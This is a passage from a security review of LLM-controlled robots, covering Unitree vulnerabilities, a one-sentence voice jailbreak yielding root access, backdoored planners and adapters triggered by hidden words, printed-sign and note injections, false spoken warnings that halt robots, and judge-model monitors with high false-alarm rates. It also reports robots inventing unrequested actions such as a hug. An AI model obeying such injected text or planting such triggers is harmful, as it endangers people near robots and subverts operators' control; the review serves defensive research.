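The nine-to-one split between vulnerabilities outside the model and in it is weaker evidence than it looks, because the auditors set out to show that the danger extends well beyond the model and gave the model only one kind of test. Their finding about the model is also the least developed of the ten. In Chinese, the robot produced insults and unsafe role-play, but the audit reports no unsafe movement. The auditors argue that the same loophole could affect movement where conversation and physical control are closely linked. The audit does not demonstrate this, but it is plausible given what RoboPAIR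 and BadRobot had already done with other hostile instructions.

### Disclosure and repairs

Two of the ten vulnerabilities were essentially public already, although Huang, Li and colleagues call all ten "previously undocumented". On 20 September 2025, security researchers had published UniPwn, an attack on the Bluetooth set-up of the Go2 and three other Unitree models. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) credits its discovery to Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre and reports their warning that an infected robot could compromise others within Bluetooth range. According to Recorded Future's *Hacking Embodied AI* (2026), UniPwn relied partly on built-in keys and a trivial authentication bypass, which are essentially the first two weaknesses in the audit.

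Unitree had known about UniPwn for months when AHA! published *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), the formal notice of the vulnerability. The notice lists the first contact with the company on 14 May 2025 and an indication from Unitree about a fix on 20 July. Current firmware on all four models was still vulnerable when the notice appeared. The Go2 audit does not mention a report to Unitree or a reply, so an owner cannot tell from it which of the ten weaknesses the company has fixed.

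Earlier, in April 2025, after researchers found a hidden remote-access route in the older Go1, Unitree said that the Go2 and its humanoids had a "more secure upgraded version" and were unaffected, according to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025). This may have been true of that route, but the assurance did not cover the Bluetooth faults. *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025) reports that Unitree set up a security department in the second half of the year. It attributes some of the faults to Unitree often shipping its robot dogs with remote login and low-level control available, to make debugging and rapid development easier. Carmakers usually turn such functions off before sale.

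More Go2 faults have come to light since the audit. VulnCheck's *Unitree Go2 Missing DDS Authentication Enables Adjacent RCE* describes an internal message channel that accepts programs from anyone on the local network. Unitree encrypts its software update files, but an attacker can obtain the key material and alter them. AHA! published this second flaw without first notifying Unitree, and *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) gives the company's past hostility to such reports as the reason. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-22294 · Unitree · Unitree Go2* (2026) notes that there is no publicly documented way to install an altered update without the owner's knowledge. That makes the flaw less dangerous in practice, but the entry lists no fix.

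### One sentence at GEEKCon

In late 2025, two researchers at GEEKCon, a security contest in Shanghai, took over a Unitree humanoid by speaking to it. The hijacked robot then infected a second robot over short-range wireless, though the second robot was not connected to any network, according to OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks*. Activant Capital's *Two Ways to Break a Robot* (2026) adds that the humanoid hit a mannequin over the head.

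The contest's own account (GEEKCON, 2025) is much shorter and does not mention a language model. It lists a special award to Shipei Qu and Zikai Xu for remotely hijacking robots through "multiple unknown vulnerabilities". The contest's rules forbid disclosing details before manufacturers have fixed the faults. Qu and Xu both work for DARKNAVY, the security company that organises GEEKCon, so the award does not independently confirm what they did.

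The researchers gave more detail at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference. In the summary of their talk, *Skynet Starter Kit*, Qu, Xu and Xiao say that a single spoken or typed sentence jailbroke the agent (a language model that can operate other software) on a Unitree humanoid. From there they obtained root access, or complete control of the operating system. They also broke in through Bluetooth, another radio link and local Wi-Fi, none of which involved the model. A fault in Unitree's cloud let them take over any G1 humanoid connected to the internet.

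Together, these accounts are good evidence that an attacker can use speech to take over a robot completely. If the reports about the second robot are right, disconnecting a robot from the network does not isolate it while its radio is on. This matters for the threat model because *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* considered only one robot. In a warehouse with several robots, each robot's diagram should include its neighbours as external entities.

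The demonstration is weaker evidence about the model as a planner. With root access, the researchers could command the motors directly, so they did not need the model to plan a blow. In a separate demonstration for Qiao, Qu also took over a humanoid in about a minute and made it rush at the reporter, swinging its fist. His colleague Xuangan Xiao described taking control remotely, then bypassing the official controller to drive the motors directly. The article does not describe any role for the language model. The second robot at GEEKCon was also compromised through a wireless signal rather than a conversation. None of the accounts gives the number of failed attempts, so the success rate of the spoken sentence is unknown.

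### A new way in to old faults

A manufacturer still should not leave securing the model until last. A voice interface is designed to accept speech from anyone nearby, so pairing and encryption can keep a stranger off the Bluetooth link but cannot stop one from talking to the robot. If Unitree had fixed every radio vulnerability but left the agent with a path to root access, the spoken sentence could still have worked.

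A conventional software fault, though, made the sentence so powerful. A jailbroken agent that can only talk will say something offensive, and one that can call a few skills may misuse them. An agent can take over the whole machine only if the surrounding software runs its output as a command with full privileges. Kohnfelder and Garg would have recognised this in 1999 as untrusted data running as code. The long-established remedy is to give each program only the rights it needs. Classical STRIDE therefore covers this fault under elevation of privilege, as long as the analyst treats speech as untrusted data even when it comes through the robot's own microphone.

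A later attack on the G1 exploited the chatbot's software without deceiving the chatbot. Security researcher Olivier Laflamme found that the service accepted uploaded reference files without properly checking where it saved them, which let an attacker on the local network run programs as root. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) attributes the attack to a missing authentication check, an unchecked file path, and a fixed encryption key stored where any program on the robot could read it. Adding a language model to a robot also adds supporting software, which a security team has to examine like any other software.

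Laflamme also found an attack that began over Bluetooth and used Unitree's cloud, which would unlock a robot's key for people who did not own the robot. He used it to spread an attack from one G1 to another, though Paganini notes that he tested only two robots in the same room (*Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, 2026). This time Unitree cooperated. Between 1 July and 6 August 2026 it added an ownership check to the cloud service, and it paid Laflamme $5,000 for the two reports. The cloud repair protected every G1 at once, but the faults in the robots themselves need new firmware. In late August, The Hacker News could not confirm any release that fixed them (*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026).

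## A planner with a hidden trigger

The attackers described so far targeted a finished robot by speaking to it, connecting to its radio or putting something in front of its camera. An attacker can also act earlier, while someone is training or adapting the planner, and plant a backdoor. A backdoor is a behaviour hidden in a model's weights that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha excluded this case by assuming that nobody had altered the cloud model.

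A group at Binghamton University built a planner with a backdoor, then a defence against harmful plans, and presented papers on both at the robotics conference IROS in 2026.

### The apple and the model hand

*MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) starts from a common arrangement in which many robots share one large language model on a central server. Because that model is general-purpose, each robot has a soft prompt, a small set of extra parameters tuned for its own work, for example in a kitchen. The robot sends the soft prompt with every instruction to steer the shared model towards suitable plans. The attacker either tunes the soft prompt or supplies the data for tuning it, and never alters the shared model.

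For the physical demonstration, the group put a robot arm on a wheeled base beside a table with toy fruit, a toy knife and a model hand. The robot normally fetches the apple, puts it on the board, picks up the knife and cuts the apple. Popular Science reports that when the instruction contained the trigger, only the last step changed, and the robot cut the model hand instead. Cutting was one of the robot's legitimate skills, so a list of permitted skills would not have prevented this unless it also restricted which objects the robot could cut.

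The paper does not report the number of robot trials. Its success rates come from tests of the planner alone, on household tasks, with seven openly available models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The score is the share of the planted steps (find a knife, grab it, cut a hand) that appear in the plan, and it ranged from 97.3% to 100%. A plan with two of the three steps still earns two-thirds of a point, so a score of 97.3% means that at least 92% of the plans contained all three. Without the trigger, harmful steps almost never appeared, and the corresponding score for clean instructions was between 99.4% and 100%.

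### Why the diagram and the tests miss it

The harmful content was already in the soft prompt when the robot arrived, so nothing looks wrong on a data flow diagram of the robot during the attack. The instruction goes to the server and a plan comes back, without anyone altering a message or impersonating anyone.

A careful analyst might draw the soft prompt as a data store and ask who can change it. If nobody has been able to since installation, the analyst would move on. Inspecting the soft prompt would not reveal a hidden trigger either, because it consists of numbers that nobody can read as instructions.

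Treating the model as an "untrusted advisor" covers part of the problem, since it already requires a plan check. But a team working from that assumption alone might not examine the supplier, or consider that the next update could introduce a backdoor that the current version lacks.

Acceptance tests miss the backdoor because buyers test a robot on the jobs they want it to do, and the trigger is not part of those jobs. Al Nahian and colleagues ran something close to an acceptance test in VirtualHome, a household simulator, with six tasks such as reading a book and turning on a light. Average task completion for the five models they tested there ranged from 37.4% to 68.8% without the backdoor and from 44.5% to 70.7% with it. Each model did slightly better with the backdoor.

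Success rates on single tasks changed a lot. One DeepSeek model's success rate at petting the cat fell from 73.8% to 36.9%, while Llama-2-7B's at watching television rose from 4.7% to 50.8%. A buyer with no clean copy for comparison could conclude nothing from such figures, especially because the clean planners also failed often.

Testing the planner with odd words is more promising. In a planner with ten triggers, words that were not triggers set off the harmful plan in up to 2.5% of cases. If that rate held for odd words in general, a tester who added one to each of a hundred instructions would have about a 92% chance of seeing at least one harmful plan. Even if none appeared, the tester would learn little about words they had not tried.

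### A valid command to turn left

Many robots check the format of a model's output before acting on it. In *From Prompt to Physical Action* (not the similarly titled analysis of the ground robot), Xie and Wei-Kocsis (2026) tested how well such a check protects against a backdoor. Their planner controls a small robot car by returning commands in JSON, a text format that labels each value. Each command gives a forward speed, a turning speed and a duration. The attacker supplies an adapter, a small add-on file that customises a larger model. Developers often share adapters through public repositories.

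In four models with a compromised adapter, an average of 83% of triggered instructions made the car turn left when the operator had asked for something else. Without the trigger, the car behaved correctly more than 93% of the time. The software accepted the malicious commands because they were correctly formed. A check on the permitted range of each value would also have passed them, since turning left is one of the car's normal actions.

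Xie and Wei-Kocsis also tried a backdoor that changed only an intermediate sentence the model produced before the command. When the software asked for the final command, the model generally still followed the operator's original instruction. A monitor that reads the intermediate text could raise an alarm over a harmless command, so it needs to examine the command that the robot will execute.

Adding a second language model that compares each command with the operator's instruction and blocks mismatches cut the attack's success rate from 83% to about 20%, with little effect on ordinary commands. But it also raised the response time from under one second to eight or nine seconds. A warehouse robot could wait that long before starting a delivery, but not when it needs to steer around a person.

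### A second model as judge

The Binghamton defence, *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), also uses a second model. It first removes every object that the plan does not involve from the scene description. For each step, the judge model then receives the proposed action, the permitted actions, the current scene and the steps so far, and decides whether the action is malicious. If the judge accepts the step, another call to a language model predicts how the action would change the scene. This helps the judge detect harm that is spread over several steps, such as putting someone's medicine in a cardboard box and later throwing the box away.

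The judge was tested on 750 ordinary household plans, with harmful behaviours inserted from a hand-written set of 91. In the hardest plans, at least five harmless steps separate the harmful ones. The tests covered six judge models and compared PROTEA with a simpler method, in which the judge reads the whole plan at once.

With the simpler method, at least 90% of every model's alarms were correct, but detection varied widely. Phi-4 caught 50.7% of the harmful plans and Grok-3-mini caught 95.5%. Going step by step substantially improved detection for the three weakest judges. For the other three, it mainly added false alarms:

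| Judge model | Harmful plans detected: whole plan | Harmful plans detected: step by step | Alarms that were correct: whole plan | Alarms that were correct: step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 92.4% | 90.2% | 80.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 85.6% | 96.3% | 75.4% |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 94.6% | 92.9% | 68.9% |

These judges flagged actions that looked suspicious in isolation, such as approaching a bin, or that were merely wasteful, such as throwing away clean towels.

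The paper does not give a false-alarm rate, meaning the share of harmless plans that the judge stops. That rate depends on the mix of plans in the test:

false-alarm rate = detection rate × (1 − correct alarms) ÷ correct alarms × (harmful plans ÷ harmless plans)

"Correct alarms" means the share of alarms that were correct. If the test had equal numbers of harmful and harmless plans, Grok-3-mini would stop about 7% of the harmless ones when reading the whole plan and about 43% when reading step by step. Almost all of a working robot's plans are harmless, so at either rate nearly every stop would be a mistake, and staff would be tempted to switch the judge off. The judges are models from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

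In Gadget's *Secret trigger words can make robots dangerous*, Shiqi Zhang, who worked on both papers, calls the defence "reasonably accurate". That is fair for detection by the better judges, but the tests did not use plans from the backdoored planner. A judge would probably object to cutting a hand, an unusually explicit harm, but the two papers do not show this. The physical demonstration for PROTEA does not settle the question either, because the robot carried out a harmful plan and threw away a medicine container.

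The two second-model checks have different weaknesses. PROTEA's judge does not receive the operator's instruction, so a trigger word there cannot reach it. But without the instruction, it also cannot detect a harmless action that nobody requested, such as the crate robot planning to go to bay 4 instead of bay 3. The check by Xie and Wei-Kocsis could catch the wrong bay because it compares the command with the instruction, but this exposes the second model to the trigger. That is dangerous if both models come from the same supplier and have the same backdoor. Altaweel and colleagues assume that the judge is trustworthy.

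### Backdoors in models without a plan

A vision-language-action model (VLA) produces no plan that a judge could read. *BadVLA* (2025) describes a backdoor in VLAs that output seven numbers at a time: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation, and one for opening or closing it. Something in the camera's view triggers the backdoor.

In simulation, the attack's average success was between 96.1% and 98.3%, depending on the kind of trigger. "Success" here means something weaker than in the MuTRAP tests. The score is

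attack success = min(1, (1 − Sₜ/Bₜ) × S꜀/B꜀)

where S is the backdoored model's success at its tasks, B is a clean model's success, and the subscripts t and c mean with and without the trigger. On one group of tasks, the clean model succeeded 96.7% of the time in both conditions. The backdoored model succeeded 95.0% of the time without the trigger and never with it, which gives (1 − 0) × 95.0/96.7, or 98.2%. The attack therefore succeeds when the robot fails at its task, whether it freezes, drops something or swings its arm. MuTRAP's attacker chooses the harmful act in advance.

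Defences for these models have to work on the model's images or internal signals. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) monitors the uncertainty inside the model as it runs. *When Attention Betrays* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) masks suspicious parts of the image and reconstructs it without them. Both report fewer successful attacks without retraining the model. But cleaning the images cannot remove every trigger, because in *State Backdoor* (2026) the trigger is the robot's own physical state. False alarms are also a problem. Two standard backdoor detectors that *ATAAT* (2026) adapted to a VLA wrongly flagged 18.4% and 62.5% of benign cases.

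Users commonly fine-tune a VLA on their own data, but the evidence is mixed on whether this removes a backdoor. *BadVLA* reports that its backdoor withstands fine-tuning, but Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, found that its success rate fell to 31.7% in one set of simulated tasks after fine-tuning on clean data. A backdoor that they planted in the base model before distribution kept a success rate of 95.3% on the same tasks and 79.8% on a real robot arm, by the same measure of failed tasks. A robot maker therefore cannot rely on its own fine-tuning to clean a model of unknown origin.

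### How realistic is the attacker?

An attacker needs a position in the supply chain, and the robotics industry has several. Adnan Siraj Rakin, another member of the Binghamton group, told Gadget that many robotics companies do not train their own language models. They may instead use one trained by a third party that knows the field or owns the hardware. That third party already has everything MuTRAP's attacker needs during tuning.

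The trigger also has to appear at the right time. In MuTRAP, someone puts it into the instruction. A person who can do that could try a jailbreak instead, as the researchers at GEEKCon did, without infiltrating a supplier. But the backdoor works almost every time, and the instruction looks nearly normal. Xie and Wei-Kocsis assume an attacker with no control over the instructions. The operator then sets off the backdoor unknowingly, so the attacker cannot choose the moment but never has to go near the robot.

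Someone who anonymously uploads a free adapter containing a backdoor takes very little risk compared with a contractor whose name and address are known. Poisoning a popular base model would affect far more robots, but it is harder because the attacker must control a model that many developers choose to download. These attacks are laboratory demonstrations, so we can't tell from them how common backdoors are in working robots. Still, an unvetted adapter is a realistic way for an attacker to get in, and a company can easily avoid this by being selective about what it installs.

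### Adding the suppliers to the diagram

STRIDE can cover this threat if the diagram starts before the robot is running, just as the Go2's diagram had to include set-up and repair. The supplier becomes an external entity, and the delivery of a model file becomes a data flow across a trust boundary. Someone could then publish an adapter under a respected company's name, which is spoofing, or tamper with the training data. If nobody recorded who trained which version, a supplier could deny responsibility.

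| Element to add | Boundary | Threat | Precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Between its developer and the company that adapts it | A backdoor that survives later fine-tuning | Record the model's origin and exact version |
| Fine-tuning data and service | Between the contractor and the robot maker | Poisoned examples or training | Keep the data, and know who supplied it and who did the training |
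| Adapter or soft prompt | Between its author and the planner | Valid commands that nobody requested | Refuse anonymous files, and compare the planner's behaviour with and without the add-on |
| Update | Between the supplier and robots in service | An untested model replaces a tested one | Repeat the tests, and keep the old version |
| Judge model | Between its supplier and the plan check | The planner and the judge share a backdoor | Use a separate supplier |

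Checking digital signatures at each of these boundaries would reveal that an outsider had replaced a file, but a supplier can sign a poisoned file. Updates need particular care because a test result applies only to the weights the team tested, and a supplier can change those weights without renaming the product.

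## Signs, images and spoken warnings that act as commands

A robot that takes instructions in ordinary language may also take them from unauthorised people. The STRIDE analysis of the ground robot described how text in a camera's view could reach the planner as an instruction, but this was an inference from attacks on other systems. Other researchers have tested printed signs, altered images and false warnings on the models that control robots, although most of these tests stop at the model's answer, before a physical robot acts on it.

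### False warnings in the transcript

*Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) describes an attacker who stops a robot with words that sound like a genuine safety warning. In a warehouse, the attacker could play the warning from a cheap loudspeaker hidden behind a shelf. Speech-recognition software would transcribe it and pass it to the planner, which would stop the crate robot. The attacker doesn't have to get past the model's safety training, because the robot's makers want it to stop when someone shouts a warning.

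The experiment used a simulated home robot with standing instructions similar to those of the Unitree Go2. At each decision, the model received a computer-generated picture of a room, the conversation so far, the current task, and a transcript of what the microphone had supposedly picked up. It then chose an action from a fixed list, such as fetching something, alerting a person or stopping. The attack was a phrase of one to five tokens (words or parts of words) in the transcript. Some of the 15 phrases were commands to stop, in English or Chinese, and others were reports of a hazard.

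Steinberg and Gal's results show how a model responds to a warning that has already been transcribed correctly, which is the easiest case for the attacker. Their experiments involved no sound or robot movement. In a noisy warehouse, an attack through a loudspeaker would sometimes fail because the warning was not transcribed correctly.

In trials with the five most effective warning phrases and no defence, Qwen3-VL-32B stopped 84.0% of the time, Gemini-3-Flash 71.0%, GPT-5-Nano 70.4% and InternVL3.5-38B 45.0%. Without a warning, undefended models stopped in fewer than 0.5% of trials.

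Orders to stop worked much better than reports of hazards. Across all models and defences, the most effective English order stopped the robot in 33.9% of trials, while most hazard reports did so in about 4% or fewer. A report that a motor was overheating stopped it in 10.9%. Steinberg and Gal say this report worked better because a camera can show that there is no spill but cannot show the inside of a motor. That is probably only part of the reason, since a gas leak is also invisible and reporting one stopped the robot in just 3.8% of trials.

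Models from Chinese laboratories reacted most strongly to Chinese, and the other two to English. The Go2 audit had already found safeguards that worked in English but not in Chinese, so a manufacturer that tests in only one language may badly underestimate the problem.

Two different warnings were more effective than the same warning twice. Qwen's stop rate rose from 45.8% with a repeated warning to 90.0% with two different ones, but Gemini's rose only from 75.0% to 77.5%. Steinberg and Gal suggest that the models treat different warnings as independent evidence of one emergency. Safety engineers want a robot to do this when several sensors agree, but here every warning comes from the same attacker. Steinberg and Gal also say that variety is two to eight times as effective as repetition, although these averages show at most a doubling.

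In at least one model, Qwen, the weakness seems to come from a general tendency to follow instructions rather than from safety training. When Steinberg and Gal tested a version with much of that training removed, the overall stop rate rose only from 13.8% to 14.5%.

### Ignoring false warnings without ignoring true ones

Steinberg and Gal tried six defences, each of which was an extra instruction to the model. They counted stops and also a broader measure, disruption, which includes needless alerts to people and replies that acknowledge the warning without continuing the task. These are the results for the five most effective phrases:

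| Extra instruction | Stops, average of four models | Any disruption, least to most affected model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.6% | 45.0% to 96.0% |
| Act only on registered voices | 57.8% | 44.0% to 100% |
| Check the warning against the camera | 30.6% | 10.8% to 86.0% |
| Continue cautiously and alert a person | 24.2% | 25.0% to 100% |
| Reason through four checks first | 22.0% | 14.2% to 100% |
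| Distrust all audio | 11.7% | 5.0% to 98.0% |
| Wait for three warnings within five seconds | 9.1% | 5.4% to 87.0% |

Telling Gemini to distrust all audio cut its disruption rate from 77.0% to 5.0%. The paper's conclusion that defences change the form of the disruption without removing it is therefore too strong for Gemini, but it fits Qwen better. Under the same instruction, Qwen stopped in only 10.0% of trials but was disrupted in 98.0%, mostly because it acknowledged the warning and did nothing else. The attack accounted for only 31.5 percentage points of that 98.0%, since Qwen often gave such replies without an attack. An acknowledgement also delays the robot by one turn, far less than a full stop does.

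The greater drawback is that the robot stops responding to most real dangers. When told to distrust all audio, all four models responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards. GPT-5-Nano, which resisted the attack best under this instruction, responded to 0.6%. Steinberg and Gal say that every defence that reduced attacks had this effect, but they give separate figures only for this one. Still, they argue persuasively that a true warning and a false one can consist of the same words, so a model that has only the transcript cannot tell them apart.

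The robot therefore needs another source of information. A temperature sensor could show whether the motor is overheating, but the models in this test had no access to such readings. Waiting for three warnings is a weaker safeguard than it appears in the table, because an attacker with a loudspeaker can play all three.

Telling the model to act only on registered voices helped little because a transcript contains no voice to check. Steinberg and Gal also tested a setup in which other software had labelled the operator's speech as verified and the attacker's as unknown. With the labels, InternVL's stop rate fell from 11.8% to 4.9%, but Qwen's rose from 12.2% to 14.0%. Such labels do not enforce access control because the model can disregard them.

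They recommend verifying voices before the transcript reaches the model, adding hardware interlocks, or using a separate classifier for safety warnings, none of which they tested. Voice verification would protect the operator's instructions, but it would also reject a warning from a visitor who sees a child walking behind the robot. Hardware that detects people, and an emergency stop button that works without the planner, would protect the child better. With those in place, the designer can make the planner less likely to act on speech.

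### Printed signs

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) put printed signs in front of a small robot car. A second car blocked its path, so the correct decision was to stop. Without a sign, GPT-4o chose to drive on in 4.28% of cases. This rose to 87.76% with a sign on the blocking car and 92.50% with a sign beside the path. For InternVL2.5 8B, the rate rose from 17.40% to 54.29% and 42.14%, respectively.

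The signs, the car's camera, the poor lighting and the lens distortion were all real, but the scores measure the model's answers to photographs, not collisions. In one answer, GPT-4o wrote that the car could hit something if it moved forward, then gave the instruction to proceed because the sign suggested that this was safe.

Burbano and colleagues used a flight simulator to test whether a sign could change where a drone landed. The drone had to make an emergency landing on one of two roofs, one clear and the other covered in debris. It always chose the clear roof when there was no sign. After they put a sign on the other roof, it landed among the debris in 92% of runs.

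Simply holding up a sign often failed. The successful signs came from a computer search over wording and colours. To run it, the attacker had to query the target model and know its standing instructions, which a passer-by could not do. But the attacker needs to run the search only once, and the resulting signs also worked on scenes the search had not included. In tests of landing, driving and tracking a vehicle, the signs redirected GPT-4o in 71% to 91% of new images.

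In a later experiment, *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) used plain notes without such a search. They laid the printed notes on a table where a robot arm was supposed to sort plastic fruit and vegetables into baskets. They combined 20 notes with three table layouts and three wordings of the task, and ran each combination ten times. Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the note most often, in 29.4% of trials, compared with 27.0% for GPT-4o and 5.0% for Qwen3-VL-32B. A note with a friendly greeting had no effect. Here too, the models answered from photographs and the arm did not move.

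Notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked, but notes made to look like orders from the system, the operator or a safety procedure worked on GPT-4o and Gemini in 56.7% to 80.0% of trials, depending on how the task was worded. In nearly every successful attack, the model's explanation mentioned the note, so the models had read it as text and given it priority over the operator's instructions.

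More detailed instructions did not help. When the operator spelled out the whole sorting rule, the overall attack success rate against Gemini rose to 41.2%, compared with 21.3% for the shortest command. Notes that claimed to replace the rule worked only when the operator had stated one.

Covering all the text in the image before passing it to the model stopped every attack. This did not hurt performance in the sorting task, which required no reading, but the crate robot may need to read the number above bay 3. Telling the models to ignore instructions in the scene reduced the attack success rate to 6.7% for GPT-4o and 0.3% for Gemini. Using a separate query to have the same model check its plan reduced it to 4.1% and 2.9%, respectively. Gemini's remaining failures in that check mostly involved notes about safety, the same weakness that Steinberg and Gal exploited with speech.

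These defences also have to deal with commands that do not look like commands. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026), which tests simulated household robots, includes an attack disguised as a notice about the condition of objects in the room. A filter that looks for commands could let such a notice through, but a robot that ignored all notices would miss the real ones.

### Images that freeze a robot

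An attack on a VLA can work through images alone. In *FreezeVLA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) altered camera images to stop the model from producing movement, changing each colour value by at most 4 on a scale from 0 to 255. The attack succeeded on 95.4% of images with OpenVLA, 73.3% with SpatialVLA and 59.8% with π0, an average of 76.2%. Random changes of the same size had no effect on SpatialVLA or π0 and froze OpenVLA 8.3% of the time.

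The attacker does not need to know what the operator will say, because each image is designed to work with many different instructions. The freeze also tends to last, because the camera's view stays the same while the robot is motionless. An attack that makes an arm swing may soon change that view and stop working. A passer-by may think the frozen robot is waiting or has finished its work.

Wang and colleagues ran these tests only on simulation benchmarks. Their attacker has full access to the model's weights and can change the digital image before the model receives it. Full access is realistic for these three models because their weights are public. Changing the image is harder on a working robot. Someone who could insert hardware behind the camera could also cut its cable, but an altered image would be much harder to notice than a cut cable.

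An attacker who uses a printed patch doesn't need access to the robot's internal systems. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that patches significantly reduced task success in simulation and in real-world tests, even when the attacker had seen only the beginning of the robot's movement. The patches made the robot fail at its task but were not designed to freeze it.

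Keeping a model's weights secret may not be enough to protect it. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) considers an attacker who can see only the actions a model outputs, and *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) tunes a patch on one model to use against others.

### What changes in STRIDE

The analysis of the ground robot already treated the surroundings as an external entity that someone could spoof. In these experiments, the robot also takes commands from its surroundings. Authentication is the usual remedy for spoofing, but a sign carries no credentials to check. Burbano and colleagues point out that authentication suits a household, where a smart speaker can accept commands from a few known people, but not a public street, where a vehicle may have to follow a road worker's sign. Even in a warehouse with a fixed staff, robots need to heed a stranger's warning.

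Since the robot often cannot establish who is speaking, its designers have to limit what unauthenticated words can change. Liu and colleagues call this the problem of "semantic authority". The robot has to interpret a piece of text and also check whether that text may change its goal, call a skill or alter a safety rule. For example, a sign could identify bay 3 for the crate robot, but not send it to bay 4. Designers have to enforce the limit outside the planner, because the models in these experiments often followed unauthenticated instructions even when told not to.

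One sensible rule is that unauthenticated words may make the robot more cautious but never less. This would keep the car from following the sign's command to drive on, but it wouldn't keep a robot from acting on a false warning, since doing so only makes the robot more cautious.

It is also harder to decide what counts as tampering. Liu and colleagues distinguish real text that the camera reads correctly from a signal that someone has corrupted, because the two need different defences. The altered image in *FreezeVLA* is ordinary tampering, which a digital signature added by the camera would reveal. A printed sign or patch would pass the same check, because the camera has recorded it faithfully. A sign that redirects the planner fits better under elevation of privilege, since a sensor reading is being treated as a command, and also under spoofing if the sign is made to look as if it came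 from the operator.

STRIDE's denial-of-service category has always covered more than floods of traffic, though many engineers associate it with those. It includes misuse of the welding cell's emergency stop, but an attacker has to reach the button to do that. A false spoken warning can stop a robot from anywhere within earshot. Steinberg and Gal consider a compromised cloud speech-recognition service the most scalable route, because it could stop a whole fleet at once.

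Tools that check for heavy network traffic or crashed programs would not detect such an attack, so the operator would have to monitor how many tasks the robots finish and how often they stop. Keeping the sound and images recorded just before each stop would also help, because an attacker can switch off a loudspeaker or take down a sign before anyone investigates.

### When stopping is itself dangerous

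Stopping a robot can be dangerous, which weakens the case for having it obey every warning. Stopping is usually safe for an arm bolted to the floor or a slow vehicle in an empty aisle. *FreezeVLA* mentions two cases where it is dangerous, a surgical procedure that halts midway and a vehicle that stops suddenly and causes a collision.

For a drone, "stop" could mean hover, land or switch off the motors. Hovering is safe only while the battery lasts, and switching off the motors makes the drone fall. Burbano and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a drone that reads a sign, restarts itself in mid-air and drops to the ground. The example shows why a planner should not be able to restart a drone in flight.

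A robot holding a load raises a similar problem. If stopping cuts power to a gripper that needs it to hold on, the robot drops the load. If the gripper stays closed, the load may hang above the person the warning was meant to protect. None of these experiments tested a robot stopping with a load, so designers have to work out the consequences for their own machine.

The robot's makers should decide how it will stop in each state it can be in, and build those decisions into the controller. The planner can then request a stop without choosing how the robot carries it out. A robot carrying a crate might lower it first, while a drone might fly to a landing place that its makers have approved.

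A frozen VLA may never send a stop request. If it sends nothing for a set time, the controller can move the robot to a safe state. This timeout would not catch the attack on OpenVLA, which makes the model send a valid command to do nothing. To detect that attack, the controller would need to check whether the task was progressing.

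## Commercial robots that move when nobody asked them to

Some robots already on sale move after remarks that ask for no movement, whereas an attacker with a printed sign or a loudspeaker gives the robot something that at least resembles an order. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four of these robots in *Lost Between Mind, Model Collaboration, and Motion*: the Unitree G1 and Go2, the AgiBot X2 and the Booster K1. The researchers come from the same two universities as the team that audited the Go2. In their tests, the attacker can only talk or type to the robot like any other user, and never explicitly commands it to act.

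They call the problem intent-action misalignment, a mismatch between what the user meant, what the planner understood and what the robot did.

### Three versions of one intention

How a name in the plan becomes a command matters more in commercial robots than it did in the crate robot, whose plan named its skills directly. The planner, a large language model, typically returns a reply for the robot to speak and, if it infers that the user wants one, an action from a fixed list. If the request is unclear, unsupported or unsafe, the planner should return no action. A translator written by the manufacturer then matches the planner's output to one of the robot's skills.

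Huang and colleagues treat the translator and the software after it as a single "small model", and compare three versions of the intention behind a movement. I_U is the user's intention, I_L is the large model's interpretation of I_U, and I_S is the small model's interpretation of I_L. When the robot works properly, I_U = I_L = I_S.

In a translation failure, the planner interprets the user's request correctly, but the robot does something else (I_U = I_L ≠ I_S). In one case, a user asked a G1 humanoid to write code containing an expression that matched the name of one of the robot's punches, and explained that the code would only print text. The planner interpreted the request correctly and wrote the code, but the translator found the punch's name in the reply, and the robot threw a straight punch.

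In a misreading, the planner misunderstands the user and the small model follows the planner, so I_U ≠ I_L ≈ I_S. For example, when someone told a G1 that its explanation was no use, the planner took this as a request to walk. Its reply included a question about whether the user wanted it to move to the left, but the system issued a walking command without waiting for an answer.

An invented goal has the same formula, but the planner interprets the words correctly and adds a goal nobody requested. When asked to imagine an embrace, an AgiBot X2 described the feeling, said it could also give a hug, and then gave one.

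A misreading is hard to distinguish from an invented goal. Huang and colleagues illustrate a misreading with a user who mentions a location, and an invented goal with a user who mentions a street. In both examples, the robot sets off. A translation failure is easier to distinguish from these two, because the distinction depends on whether the plan included any movement.

### How TARS searches

The researchers built a tool called TARS to find such cases. It adapts fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it large numbers of altered inputs and watching for crashes. An unrequested action such as a hug doesn't register as a crash, so TARS also has to judge whether the input justified the action. It has no access to the planner's instructions or the translator's code, so it relies on what the robot says and does.

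TARS runs two separate searches. One starts from the robot's list of actions. A language model suggests things loosely associated with each action, and filters remove the action's name, close paraphrases and anything phrased as an order. TARS then has to decide which kinds of text to spend its limited number of trials on. For each action, it scores each kind of text by

score = average reward + γ √(2 ln(n + 1) ÷ (m + 1))

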